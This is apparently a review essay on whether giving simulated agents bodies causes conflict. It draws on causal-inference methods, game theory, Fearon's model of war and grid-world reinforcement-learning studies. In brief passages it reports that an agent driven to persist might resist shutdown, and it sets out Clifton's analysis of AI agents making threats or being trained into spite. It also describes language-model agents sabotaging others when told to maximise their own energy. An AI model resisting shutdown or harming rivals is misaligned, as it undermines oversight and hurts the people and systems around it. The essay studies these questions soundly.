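# What multi-agent benchmarks can show about embodiment as a cause of conflict

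## Embodiment, the other causes of conflict, and confounding

Multi-agent simulations are computer programs in which several artificial agents act in a shared world and affect one another's results. Researchers use them to study cooperation, competition and social order because they can run the same situation many times and change a single rule between runs. Some agents learn by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that bring reward. Others are large language models, which receive a description of their situation in words and answer with an action. A benchmark suite, such as Melting Pot or Neural MMO, is a collection of these worlds with a common way of scoring. Other simulations are towns, such as Emergence World, whose residents are language-model agents.

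In many of these worlds the agents have something like a body. Each has a location on a map, sees only what is near, runs low on food or health, and can hurt the others. The agents also come into conflict, meaning that they harm or take from one another against the victim's interest, though each study measures something narrower, such as attacks, thefts or sabotage. This raises the question of whether agents with bodies fight more because they have bodies.

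Testing whether embodiment causes conflict means estimating how much conflict would change if agents gained or lost their bodies while everything else stayed the same. Other conditions rarely stay the same, because a world with bodies usually also has scarce food, weapons, a scoring rule and, for language models, a set of instructions. Any of these could cause conflict among agents without bodies. Most designers of these worlds were not trying to separate such causes, so a benchmark that fails to separate them may still be good for its intended purpose.

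### Two expectations

One argument is that having a body makes agents rivals. A body needs energy, and the food that one agent eats is gone for the rest. A body takes up room, so two agents can want the same spot. Because others can damage its body, an agent has some reason to treat a stranger as a threat, perhaps even to strike first. Simulated survival worlds often combine these features, as in the grid world of *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), where agents have an energy store, a position and an attack action.

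Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, expect something close to the opposite. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments. They start from the fact that an embodied agent is part of the world it acts in, so events there can change its sensors, its limbs or the policy by which it picks actions. The agent is vulnerable to the extent that such changes push it towards a terminal state, which no action can get it out of. It will end up in one unless it counteracts these changes. An agent that lasts must therefore have a homeostatic drive, which keeps it working to hold its internal condition within the range that allows it to carry on.

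Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that, over a long horizon, the agent serves that drive best by maximising its empowerment, a measure from information theory of how far its actions influence the variety of future states. A terminal state has zero empowerment, since the same thing follows whatever the agent does. Other agents matter because they can increase or reduce the number of states the agent can reach. Two agents that pool resources and information can reach states that neither could reach alone, so each gains by keeping the other able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues also argue that an agent with imperfect control even over its own body has no sharp line between itself and its surroundings, and may come to treat a reliable partner as part of what it has to maintain.

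Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge some of the argument's weaknesses. Where empowerment is effectively zero-sum, so that one agent's options grow only as another's shrink, agents may well restrict each other. They reply that this often backfires in open-ended worlds, because it leaves everyone with fewer reachable futures. They also accept that an agent with a drive to persist might resist shutdown. They leave to future research how empowerment maximisation works in competitive settings, although that is most of the question for anyone interested in conflict.

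One experiment bears directly on the step from vulnerability to care. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained agents whose only reward was a fall in their own drive, roughly the distance between their energy level and the level they should have. In the simplest of three worlds one agent, the Possessor, has food and chooses at each step whether to eat it or pass it on, while the other, the Partner, can only wait. A Possessor with a drive of its own and nothing more rarely passed the food. Showing it the Partner's energy level made no difference. It learned to share only when Yoshida and Man added the Partner's drive to its own:

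D = D(Possessor) + 0.5 × D(Partner)

The pattern also held when the Possessor had to carry the food along a row of five positions, and on an open field where an exhausted agent could not move again until the other fed it. In a version of the row world where the Possessor had to infer the Partner's state from outward signs, pairs survived for about 350 steps when the Possessor only knew of the Partner's need and for more than 2,100 steps when it shared the drive.

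So energy need and vulnerability did not produce care by themselves; the designers had to build the link. Christov-Moore and colleagues take this as support for their view that care appears when the self extends to others, but it fits poorly with the idea that vulnerability itself brings about that extension. A defender could answer that the agents were never mortal in the required sense. The paper on care reserves "mortal" for agents that no outside reset can rescue, and here a new episode began after each failure. The agents also had no means of attack, and the most harmful thing a Possessor could do was eat. The experiment therefore provides evidence about helping, but doesn't show what a vulnerable agent would do if it could attack.

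Embodiment would be expected to lead to rivalry only if food runs short or agents want something else they cannot share, and to care only if agents will depend on each other later and look far enough ahead to foresee it. If either expectation is right, the effect of a body depends on its surroundings, so a single comparison between agents with and without bodies will show little about whether embodiment causes conflict.

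### The parts of a body

A simulated agent can be called embodied if it has a bounded presence in a world, meaning a location, limited movement and perception, and a state that others can damage. *TEVSER*, a theory of self-representation, similarly accepts either a physical body or a bounded presence in a virtual environment. *Embodiment and Computational Creativity* (2021) also recognises virtual embodiment, where a simulated body and its environment act on each other. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) uses a stricter engineering definition, which covers machines such as industrial robot arms and unmanned vehicles and explicitly excludes simulations. Under that definition, no agent in Melting Pot or Neural MMO has a body, so experiments in those benchmarks could not show whether embodiment causes conflict.

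Even the looser definition of embodiment covers several things at once, which is a familiar problem in causal research. Bulbulia (2024), in *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, gives the example of weight loss, a poorly defined treatment because people lose weight through exercise, diet, depression, cancer or amputation. An "effect of weight loss" would mix the effects of all of these. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, met a similar difficulty in political science and proposed treating race as a bundle of elements. Embodiment can be divided in the same way, and this is easy in a simulation because a designer can switch most of the elements on or off separately.

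| Part of the body | How a designer can remove it | How it might affect conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Let every agent reach every other at all times | Neighbours compete for a place; distance protects |
| Limited movement | Let agents jump anywhere at no cost | An agent cannot leave a quarrel or an empty patch |
| Limited sight | Show every agent the whole world | Agents can surprise each other, and thieves go unseen |
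| Energy need | Refill the energy store automatically | Hunger is a motive for taking food |
| Damageable state | Let attacks leave health and abilities intact | Agents have something to lose, and to avenge |
| Power to block or strike | Let agents pass through each other and drop the attack action | Without it there is no means of bodily harm |

Christov-Moore and colleagues list finer adjustments that make an agent's equipment depend on its condition: masking part of what it perceives, weakening its motors as damage builds up, and tying the sharpness of its sight to its energy store. To support a causal claim, the same agent should appear with and without the part in question. *How Does Embodiment Affect the Human Perception of Computational Creativity?* (2022), a framework for experiments on how people judge creative machines, makes embodiment the independent variable and allows its values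 to be either different systems or one system with a modified body. Using different systems confounds the effect of the body with the effects of any other differences between them.

### The other drivers

A conflict driver is any variable that can raise or lower conflict. Besides the parts of the body, seven come up again and again in these simulations:

- scarcity, where there is less of a resource than the agents together need or want;
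- payoff structure, or what each agent gains or loses for each combination of actions (in a social dilemma each gains by acting selfishly, but all lose if all do);
- memory, without which an agent can neither retaliate for an old injury nor return a favour;
- communication, which agents can use to make agreements and also to threaten or mislead;
- role instructions, such as an order to maximise one's own score, or a character to play;
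- permitted actions, since nobody steals in a world that has no way to steal;
- type of agent, meaning the learning method or the particular language model.

An agent's ability to strike is both part of its body and one of its permitted actions. This overlap matters less than it may seem, because a designer can give a hostile action to agents that have no location and see whether they use it.

Payoffs are easy to mistake for bodily motives. In *Group Cohesion in Multi-Agent Scenarios as an Emergent Behavior* (2022), simulated agents with needs for food, company ("affiliation"), certainty and competence attacked their neighbours early in a run. At that point they lacked only certainty and competence, not food, and the designers had calibrated the simulation so that a successful attack brought the greatest reward in competence. When hunger set in, it led to a rather peaceful routine in which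 an agent walked to the nearest food source and a friend followed. Later outbursts could come from an agent that wanted company and had been repeatedly rejected. An observer who saw only the map, the agents' hunger and the attacks would probably have attributed the attacks to hunger.

### Fixed, varied and bundled variables

A study can fix, vary or bundle each driver of conflict. A fixed driver never changes, so the study provides no information about its effect. A varied driver changes alone, while a bundled driver changes only together with others. Bundling produces confounding, in which an analyst attributes a difference in conflict to one variable although another cause of conflict changed with it.

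When embodiment always occurs together with another cause of conflict, collecting more of the same data can't separate their effects. Bulbulia describes the condition this violates, positivity, which requires every level of the treatment to have some chance of occurring at every level of the other variables that matter. If all the embodied agents live with scarcity and all the bodiless ones with plenty, no statistical adjustment can show what embodied agents would do with plenty, because none were observed with it. Bulbulia is writing about real-world data, where researchers often can't fix this problem. In a simulation, the designer chooses the conditions, and can separate the two causes by adding a set of runs with the missing combinations.

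In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) changed one feature of a baseline simulation at a time, so a change in behaviour has one candidate cause. Five language-model agents earn energy by answering exam questions, which the simulation presents as jobs, and use energy for every token (roughly, a fragment of a word) they generate. In separate versions, the researchers cut the jobs on offer from twelve to six per round, removed the agents' memory, removed the discussion before each decision, made small and large models use the same energy per token, and allowed sabotage. They ran every version both with agents told to maximise their own energy and with agents told to maximise the group's total. They did not combine the changes so, for example, the experiments cannot show whether sabotage would have been more common when jobs were scarce.

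### An invented example

The invented figures below show how much a study can miss by leaving out a combination. Suppose a researcher runs all four combinations of body and scarcity, and measures conflict as the share of encounters that end in an attack. This is a factorial design, an experiment that includes every combination of the chosen values.

| | Plenty | Scarcity |
|---|---|---|
| No body | 5% | 25% |
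| Body | 5% | 45% |

Now suppose that the researcher had run only two of the four: bodiless agents with plenty, and embodied agents with scarcity. The difference is 40 percentage points, and the headline would be that embodiment raises conflict from 5% to 45%. With the whole table in hand the account changes. Scarcity alone adds 20 points (25 − 5). The body alone adds nothing (5 − 5). The other 20 points arise only where the two occur together:

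45 − 25 − 5 + 5 = 20

This is their interaction, meaning the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. Epidemiologists use the same contrast, Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀, where Y is the outcome and the subscripts show whether each cause is present.

Dividing those 20 points between embodiment and scarcity requires an arbitrary rule. Embodied agents with scarce food have a conflict rate of 45%. Removing their bodies would lower it by 20 points, and ending the scarcity would lower it by 40. Each figure is correct for that change made alone. They add up to 60 points, but making both changes would lower the rate by only 40, because each figure includes the whole 20-point interaction.

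A researcher who changes one thing at a time from the peaceful baseline would miss the interaction. They would find that scarcity adds 20 percentage points and having a body adds none, so they would predict 25% for the combination, but the table shows 45%. They would conclude that bodies are harmless, which is true in this invented world only when food isn't scarce.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* points out that the presence and size of an interaction also depend on whether one adds effects or multiplies them. Bulbulia illustrates this with the closely related case of one treatment in two groups, where it raises the outcome from 5 to 10 in one group and from 15 to 20 in the other. The effects are equal by subtraction, but by division they are 2 and about 1.33. The choice of scale does not matter in the table above, since scarcity multiplies conflict by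 five without bodies and by nine with them. It will frequently matter with real conflict rates, which often start close to zero, so a study should fix its scale before counting attacks.

### Mediators, and the case of energy

In the example, the researcher imposed scarcity as a separate condition, but other variables result from having a body. For instance, having a body could create a need for food, which then leads to fighting. The need for food would be a mediator, a variable through which a cause acts. Holding a confounder constant removes an error, but doing the same with a mediator removes part of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

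Mediation and interaction can also occur together. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie of a drug that activates a protein and then attacks the disease jointly with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein works without the other, so the direct effect and the effect through the protein alone are both zero, even though the patient recovers. A "body alone" effect of zero is therefore weak evidence that bodies do not contribute to conflict.

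These paths are hard to separate in human research. Researchers would have to observe people who receive the treatment while their mediator stays at the value it would have had without the treatment, and as Bulbulia explains, nobody can observe that in any individual. Simulations have an advantage because a designer can give an agent a body and hold its hunger at zero.

Definitions of embodiment differ on whether it includes hunger. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) counts metabolic cost among the constraints of embodiment and calls such constraints constitutive of intelligence. *Mind the matter* follows the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio, who proposed robots with fragile bodies that must stay within a narrow range of viable states. Both papers treat the need for upkeep as close to essential to having a body. But an agent with a place on a map, a short range of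 sight and a breakable shell can meet the definition by bounded presence without ever needing to eat.

Agents can also need resources to survive without having a physical location. In *The Energy Society*, which has no map, an agent that runs out of energy deactivates until another agent donates some. An agent could spend 10 units of energy to sabotage a job so that whoever attempted it earned nothing. Only one of the five agents did this, four times, and only when instructed to maximise its own energy. Under that instruction, no agent in the baseline donated anything. When the goal was to maximise the group's total, one of the small models spent 29% of its actions on donations. Agents needed energy under both instructions, so the difference in donations is due to the instruction. The result is weak evidence about the effect of need itself, because it comes from five small models and five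 runs per condition, but it does show that agents can face a threat to their survival without much open aggression.

Whether those agents count as disembodied again depends on the definition of embodiment. Christov-Moore and colleagues list having to use energy to compute as a simulated bodily condition, and this is almost exactly what Hansen and colleagues built. The same list includes limits on memory and noise in communication, so two more of the seven drivers could be reclassified as parts of a body.

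If the columns of the invented table now stand for agents without and with a need for energy, and its four numbers stay the same, the effect of a body depends on how the need is treated. If the need is treated as a separate cause, the fair comparison holds it constant, and the effect of a body is 0 points among agents without the need and 20 among agents with it. The 40-point difference between agents with neither a body nor the need and agents with both is then confounded. If the need is treated as part of a body, or as something a body brings with it, that same comparison is the fair one, and the effect is 40 points. *Relationship between mediation analysis and the structured life course approach* presents a four-way decomposition that separates these contributions. If only embodied agents have the need, it assigns 0 points to the body directly, 20 to the need alone and 20 to the need in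 combination with the rest of the body.

Both readers' arithmetic is correct, and more runs would not make them agree on one number. Both can get their answer from a study that reports all four cells, but only the second reader can get one from a study that reports just the two extremes.

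## What theory says about space, payoffs and conflict without bodies

Location is the easiest part of a body to study on its own. Some models in evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of which behaviours spread through a population, give players fixed neighbours but no hunger, injury or movement. Theorists compare these with a well-mixed population, in which anyone can meet anyone. In these models, dealing only with neighbours can make players more or less cooperative, depending on the payoffs and sometimes on how players copy each other.

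### How clusters protect cooperators

Nowak and May (1992), in *Evolutionary games and spatial chaos*, put players on a square grid. Each player either cooperates with everyone or defects against everyone. In the main version, each player plays its eight neighbours and itself. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns T, a number above 1, and the cooperator earns nothing. After each round, every player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.

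In a well-mixed population defectors take over, since a defector earns T times as much as a cooperator from the same partners. On the lattice, cooperators can survive. Along a straight border between cooperators and defectors, a cooperator counts itself and five cooperating neighbours, so it scores 6. The defector facing it touches three cooperators and scores 3T, so it switches if T is below 2. Defectors do better at the corner of a block, where a defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T. The best-placed cooperators nearby score 9, so defection spreads from the corner if T is above 1.8.

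Between 1.8 and 2, each strategy can invade the other, and the lattice produces the endlessly shifting patterns that gave the paper its title. Above 2, blocks of cooperators can no longer grow. This range depends on the assumption that players also play themselves. Without it, the same counting gives 1.6 to about 1.67.

These payoffs are a borderline case of the prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator who meets a defector does no worse than a second defector would. In the full version, the cooperator does worse. In *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, Doebeli and Hauert (2005) review simulations of the full version and conclude that clusters still protect cooperators, but only over a rather small range of payoffs. Their rough argument is that a rare cooperator has about one cooperating neighbour. It therefore receives one benefit, b, but bears the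 cost of helping, c, for each of its n neighbours, so it can spread only if b is greater than nc.

### The same lattice with other payoffs

In the snowdrift game, a cooperator shares in the benefit of their own effort, which in the prisoner's dilemma goes only to the other player. Two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each gains b from getting home and loses c by clearing the road alone, or c/2 if both shovel. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but if b exceeds c, a driver who expects the other to stay in the car does better to shovel alone. The table gives the payoffs for both games, using b = 3 and c = 2 as an example.

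| Own action / other's action | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate / cooperate | b − c = 1 | b − c/2 = 2 |
| Cooperate / defect | −c = −2 | b − c = 1 |
| Defect / cooperate | b = 3 | b = 3 |
| Defect / defect | 0 | 0 |

In a well-mixed population where a fraction x of players cooperate, a cooperator in the snowdrift game earns x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) on average, and a defector earns xb. The population settles where these are equal:

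x = 1 − c/(2b − c)

In the example, half of the players cooperate. They earn 1.5 on average, less than the 2 they would get if everyone cooperated, so this is still a social dilemma.

Hauert and Doebeli (2004) put the snowdrift game on a lattice and found that the share of cooperators usually fell below the well-mixed level. Space helped only when the cost-to-benefit ratio of cooperation was very low. When the ratio was high, cooperators died out on the lattice, although they would have survived at the same ratio in a well-mixed population.

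The difference comes from the shape of the clusters. In the snowdrift game, a player does best to do the opposite of its neighbour, so cooperators don't form solid blocks. Taylor and Day (2004), in *Cooperate with thy neighbour?*, describe the clusters as fingers that extend among the defectors, so that nearly every cooperator has a defector beside it. In the prisoner's dilemma the clusters are rounder, and the cooperators inside them interact only with other cooperators.

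The snowdrift game has the same structure as Hawk-Dove, a model of animal fights in which cooperating means making a display and defecting means escalating. In those terms, escalation can become more common when animals interact only with their neighbours.

With b = 3 and c = 2, a lattice would lower cooperation in the snowdrift game and have no effect on it in the prisoner's dilemma, where c is too high relative to b for clusters of cooperators to form. Changing the payoffs can also turn one game into the other. If the cost of clearing the road rises to 4 and the benefit of getting home stays at 3, a driver who shovels alone loses 1, and the drivers are in a prisoner's dilemma, which Taylor and Day call the blizzard game. Cooperation in the well-mixed population drops from 50% to zero, so space cannot reduce it further. A designer could therefore remove a harmful effect of space by making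 a shared task harder, without changing the map.

### Copying rules and fixed partners

On his tutorial site, EvoLudo, Hauert describes the contrast between the two games as very robust. It holds on square, triangular and hexagonal lattices, whether all sites update together or one at a time. In these simulations, a neighbour can take over a site only if its payoff was higher than the occupant's, and its chance of doing so grows with the difference.

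The copying rule matters more than the shape of the lattice. In EvoLudo's *Social Dilemmas*, which compares games in groups of five, space does the most harm under rules of the kind just described. It does harm over a much smaller range of payoffs under Moran-type rules, where players reproduce in proportion to their success. Under one of these, death-birth updating, a player dies at random and its neighbours compete for the empty site, and the harm essentially disappears. Agents that learn by reinforcement or run on a language model follow none of these rules exactly, so the lattice models can't predict even the direction of space's effect on them.

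Where space helps cooperators, the benefit may come from having the same few partners rather than from geometry. Doebeli and Hauert report that in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators survive over a wider range of payoffs on certain random networks than on a lattice. Each player on these networks keeps the same few partners, but they can come from anywhere in the population. Bodiless agents with a fixed list of contacts could have the same advantage.

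Location can also reduce fighting by determining who gives way. In Hawk-Dove, a player using the Bourgeois strategy escalates when it holds a territory and retreats when it does not. Doebeli and Hauert note that under suitable conditions this strategy does better than both always escalating and always retreating. Two Bourgeois players never fight over a territory that one of them clearly holds. Presumably any difference both players could see, such as who arrived first, would also work.

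Players in the lattice models have a location but lack other features of a body. They cannot walk away, go hungry or be injured, though a neighbour can replace them, and they have no use for sight because their strategies ignore what others do. The models test the effect of having fixed neighbours and show that it depends on the payoffs. An audit of a benchmark should therefore treat a measured effect of spatial contact as specific to that study's payoff structure. For example, finding that neighbours cooperate more in a world with prisoner's dilemma payoffs is no evidence about a world where an agent would rather do a shared job alone than leave it undone.

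### Fighting over $100

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that war brings losses to both sides, so both would be better off agreeing on the likely result without fighting. Although Fearon was writing about states, which have land and armies, his basic model contains only a prize, the odds of winning it and what each side would lose by fighting, and the two parties need no location.

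In his example, two parties can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. Fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Unless they enjoy gambling, both therefore prefer any split that gives each of them between $30 and $70. So wanting the same scarce thing and having the means to fight over it isn't enough to explain why they fight. Something must also prevent them from agreeing on a split or keeping to it.

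Fearon's first explanation is private information combined with a reason to misrepresent it. As an invented example, suppose that party A makes party B a single offer for dividing $100. A fight would cost B either $5 or $40, with equal probability, and only B knows which. Fighting is worth $45 to B if its cost is $5, and $10 if its cost is $40. If A offers $45, B will always accept, and A keeps $55. If A offers $10, it keeps $90 when B's cost is high, but faces a fight worth $30 to A when B's cost is low. The second offer is worth $60 to A on average, so A makes it and accepts a 50% chance of a fight. B cannot prevent this by announcing that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

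The second explanation is that the parties know of a good deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. Suppose that whoever strikes first wins 65% of the time. A surprise attack is now worth $45, so only splits that give each side between $45 and $55 are safe. If the first striker wins 75% of the time, an attack is worth $55 to each side. A safe split would then have to total at least $110, but there is only $100 to divide. Repeated dealings don't solve this if the first blow can eliminate the victim, since nobody is left to retaliate.

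For a related reason, a party whose strength is declining may attack now because the rival cannot promise to keep its demands modest after growing stronger. Fearon applies the same reasoning to strategic territory. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Geography matters in that case because holding the islands would have changed what each side could demand later.

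Fearon finds the third explanation, indivisible goods, less convincing. If nobody can split the $100, one side gets nothing and would rather fight for an expected $30. But the parties could toss a coin, which is worth $50 to each on average, or take turns, or one could compensate the other. The loser of a coin toss could still gain $30 on average by fighting, so both must be able to commit to the result beforehand. In this example, an indivisible good leads to a fight only because the parties also have a commitment problem.

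Fearon acknowledges that private information and the lack of an enforcer are constant features of international politics, so they alone cannot explain why only some disputes end in war. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, goes further and argues that his conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war starts is partly a matter of chance. If this also holds for artificial agents, researchers can learn little about the cause of a fight from a single run and need to compare rates of fighting over many runs.

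### From states to artificial agents

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton applies this framework to artificial general intelligences, or AI systems with broadly human abilities. The post is part of a series by Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) on how technical work might reduce such conflict. Clifton keeps private information and commitment problems as causes of conflict and adds miscoordination. For example, two agents might each commit to accepting no less than $60 of the $100, each expecting the other to settle for less. Clifton's own example is a game of Chicken (another name for the snowdrift game) in which neither player swerves.

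Software agents may have ways to avoid conflict that states lack. Clifton suggests that they could let each other inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor that carries out a treaty. But building such safeguards takes time, which an agent may not have if delay would leave it behind its rivals. Agents might also become able to start a destructive conflict before they can build any safeguards. Better commitment also makes threats more credible, not just promises, and agents can still commit to incompatible demands.

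Clifton also considers agents that partly want conflict. If each agent counts every dollar the other gets as a loss of 50 cents to itself, the range of acceptable splits in Fearon's example shrinks from $30–$70 to about $43–$57. Clifton warns that training could produce such spite if it selects agents for outscoring their opponents, because an agent can then gain by giving up some of its own score to lower a rival's.

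All this theory assumes that agents maximise expected utility. Today's language-model agents may also fight because they misread a rule or reason badly, which the theory leaves out. It still shows that conflict doesn't need a body, as did the sabotage in *The Energy Society*, which had no map. When agents attack each other in an embodied world, the cause may be one that would also produce conflict between two programs exchanging offers. A researcher could test this by giving agents without bodies the same prize, odds, losses from fighting and information.

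Some of these causes may come from having a body. Limited sight can hide an agent's strength from others, and being able to approach unseen can give an advantage to whoever strikes first. Embodiment would then cause conflict partly through private information. To measure how much of the body's effect comes from private information about strength, a designer could show every agent how strong the others are, leave their bodies otherwise unchanged, and see whether attacks become less common.

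## Grid-world experiments that vary scarcity and layout

In 2017, researchers at DeepMind published two studies of agents that, unlike the players in the lattice models, could move, aim and learn from reward. The agents were small neural networks. The researchers varied the food supply and the walls but not the agents' bodies, so the results show only how scarcity and layout affect agents that already have bodies.

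### Gathering

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put two players on a grid with a patch of apples. Each player sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. At every step it can move one square, turn, stand still or fire a beam straight ahead. Picking an apple earns 1 point, and the apple grows back after a set number of steps. A player hit twice by the beam is out of the game for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses points for a hit, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other player is away.

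Each player learns separately with a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from each action. Players have no energy store and cannot starve, so scarcity in Gathering means only that fewer points are available.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a hit removed a player from the game. They measured conflict by how often players fired their beams while both were in the game, counting misses as well as hits. After 40 million training steps, players fired more when apples regrew slowly and when a hit removed the victim for longer. When apples regrew very quickly, even players that weighted future rewards heavily did not learn to attack, because one player could not have picked all the apples even alone.

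Leibo and colleagues link high aggression to scarcity or long removal in their main text, but to the combination of the two in the caption to their graph. The caption implies an interaction, but they do not estimate its size.

They call the removal time "conflict-cost", which may mislead readers who know Fearon's model. In Fearon's example, fighting costs both sides, so a higher cost leaves more room for a deal. In Gathering, a hit hurts the victim and benefits the attacker. This makes a longer removal time closer to Fearon's first-strike advantage, so it is not surprising that it led to more firing.

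Leibo and colleagues also worked out which kind of social dilemma the players faced. They took peaceful players, trained with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive players, trained with scarce apples and long removals, then matched the players in pairs and averaged the scores. When the result was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. An aggressive player did well against a peaceful one. Two aggressive players removed each other in turn, so each had some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never got.

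They repeated the calculation for each regrowth and removal time because these settings change the payoffs of attacking and holding back. Scarcity thus affects fighting by changing these payoffs.

Gathering always has two players, so it separates scarcity from crowding. The population varies in *Survivor*, a game in *Scalable Centralized Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradients* (2018), where agents earn 5 points for eating and lose 0.1 for attacking another agent. With 225 agents, they gathered food and did not kill each other. With 630, those near the food rushed towards it and those further away started killing. The larger population had less food per agent, but each agent also had more rivals within reach, so the comparison does not separate the effects of scarcity and crowding.

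No direct replication of the Gathering experiment seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version that fixes both regrowth and removal at 25 steps. In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego (2026) had language models write a program to maximize the total score of four Gathering agents. The agents ended up with almost equal shares, although they still had positions and beams. But one program controlled all four and had access to the whole map. As Gallego points out, this turns the dilemma into a coordination problem, so the result cannot show how self-interested agents would behave.

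### Wolfpack and the difficulty of aiming

In Wolfpack, the second game in the 2017 study, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance, called the capture radius, earns a reward, and the reward is larger if both wolves are within that distance. Leibo and colleagues found that the average number of wolves at a capture rose with the capture radius and with the bonus for hunting together.

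The radius is a setting for spatial contact that determines how close the wolves must be to share a catch. However, the measure counts any wolf inside the radius, so a larger radius could raise the count even if the wolves moved as before. Wolfpack also provides little evidence about violence, because the most selfish thing a wolf can do to its partner is catch the prey alone.

Wolfpack can have the same prisoner's dilemma payoffs as Gathering, yet the size of the neural network had opposite effects in the two games. Larger networks led to more beam use in Gathering and fewer lone captures in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues attribute the difference to which behaviour is harder to learn. A Gathering player can pick apples while almost ignoring its rival, but to attack it must aim its beam. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone because it takes coordination.

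This suggests that a body could reduce conflict by making agents aim their attacks. If firing always hit the rival wherever it stood, a small network might attack as often as a large one. Nobody tested this in Gathering, but the possibility is a reason to be cautious about peaceful results in worlds where attacks need aim, because the agents may have been unable to fight well rather than unwilling to fight.

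### Twelve agents and a shared orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, used a similar world with twelve agents. Here, one hit removes an agent for 25 steps, and an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are near it. (Commons Harvest, in the Melting Pot suite, is a later version of this game.)

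| Apples within two squares | Chance of regrowth at each step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Once agents have picked every apple in a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but if they all do, the apples soon run out. When Perolat and colleagues trained a single agent on a small map, it learned to leave enough apples for the patch to recover.

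They used four measures of how a group was doing:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. If one of two agents collects 30 apples and the other 10, equality is 0.75.
- Sustainability is the average step at which agents collect their apples. It is low if they strip the map early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play, which is 12 if nobody is hit.

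Peace measures time lost to attacks rather than the number of attacks. Each hit removes an agent for 25 steps, so 40 hits in a 1,000-step episode take away 40 × 25 = 1,000 agent-steps and lower peace by 1. If removal lasted 50 steps, the same 40 hits would lower it by 2. Peace is therefore a poor way to compare how often agents attack when removal times differ, and it isn't interchangeable with the beam-use rate in Gathering.

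Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam, which brought them no benefit. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. From about episode 1,500, they learned to hit rivals with the beam when apples were scarce, and later when apples were more plentiful too. Peace fell steadily while efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels. With some agents always out of the game, the rest could harvest without exhausting the apples.

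Perolat and colleagues also trained agents with the beam disabled, and these agents often used up the apples before the episode ended. By the peace measure, this world has no conflict, but an agent that strips a shared patch also takes from the others against their interest. Whether disabling the beam reduced conflict therefore depends on whether depletion counts as conflict or only hits do. The power to strike is both part of an agent's body and an action the environment permits, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two.

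Later papers have not always found the same three phases. *Gossip Agents* (2026) describes them as an established pattern, in which agents preserve the apples by excluding rivals rather than by restraint. In *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), however, rewards for groups using two baseline learning methods peaked early, then fell and settled well below the peak without recovering.

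In *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026), a hit only moves the victim to a random starting place. Under most of the learning methods tested, agents almost stopped firing and still had apples left at the end. That fits the finding from Gathering that a shorter removal leads to less firing. But the papers also used different learning methods, some designed for fairness, so the comparison is confounded.

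### Walls and territory

An agent that could keep others away from a patch would have good reason to look after it. To test whether agents would learn this, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents. That agent guarded a small territory, generally kept its apples growing and collected more than the others, which exhausted the apples on most of the map.

They then gave every agent a beam and varied how easily an agent could defend a patch. Three maps had apples in the same places but different walls. The first had four walled regions with one entrance each, the second had three entrances to each region, and the third had no interior walls. Equality was lower where agents could exclude each other more easily, because the first agent to learn to guard a region took a large share of the apples. On the single-entrance map, this advantage faded as the others learned.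 On a fourth map, where apples grew closer together in one of the walled regions and so grew back faster, the others never caught up.

The three matched maps differ only in their walls, so comparing them supports the claim that layout affects inequality. The comparison can't show whether layout affects fighting, because Perolat and colleagues do not report peace for these maps. Agents guarding a single entrance might have needed many hits to keep others out, or so few that the most unequal map was also the most peaceful.

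### Losing fights and surviving

An older series of simulations used agents that followed fixed rules on an open plane. Scheutz and Schermerhorn (2003), in *The Role of Social Control Systems in Conflict Resolution*, gave each agent a probability of fighting or retreating when it met another. Encounters continued until at least one agent retreated. Among groups of a single type, those whose agents always fought had about a third as many survivors as the others.

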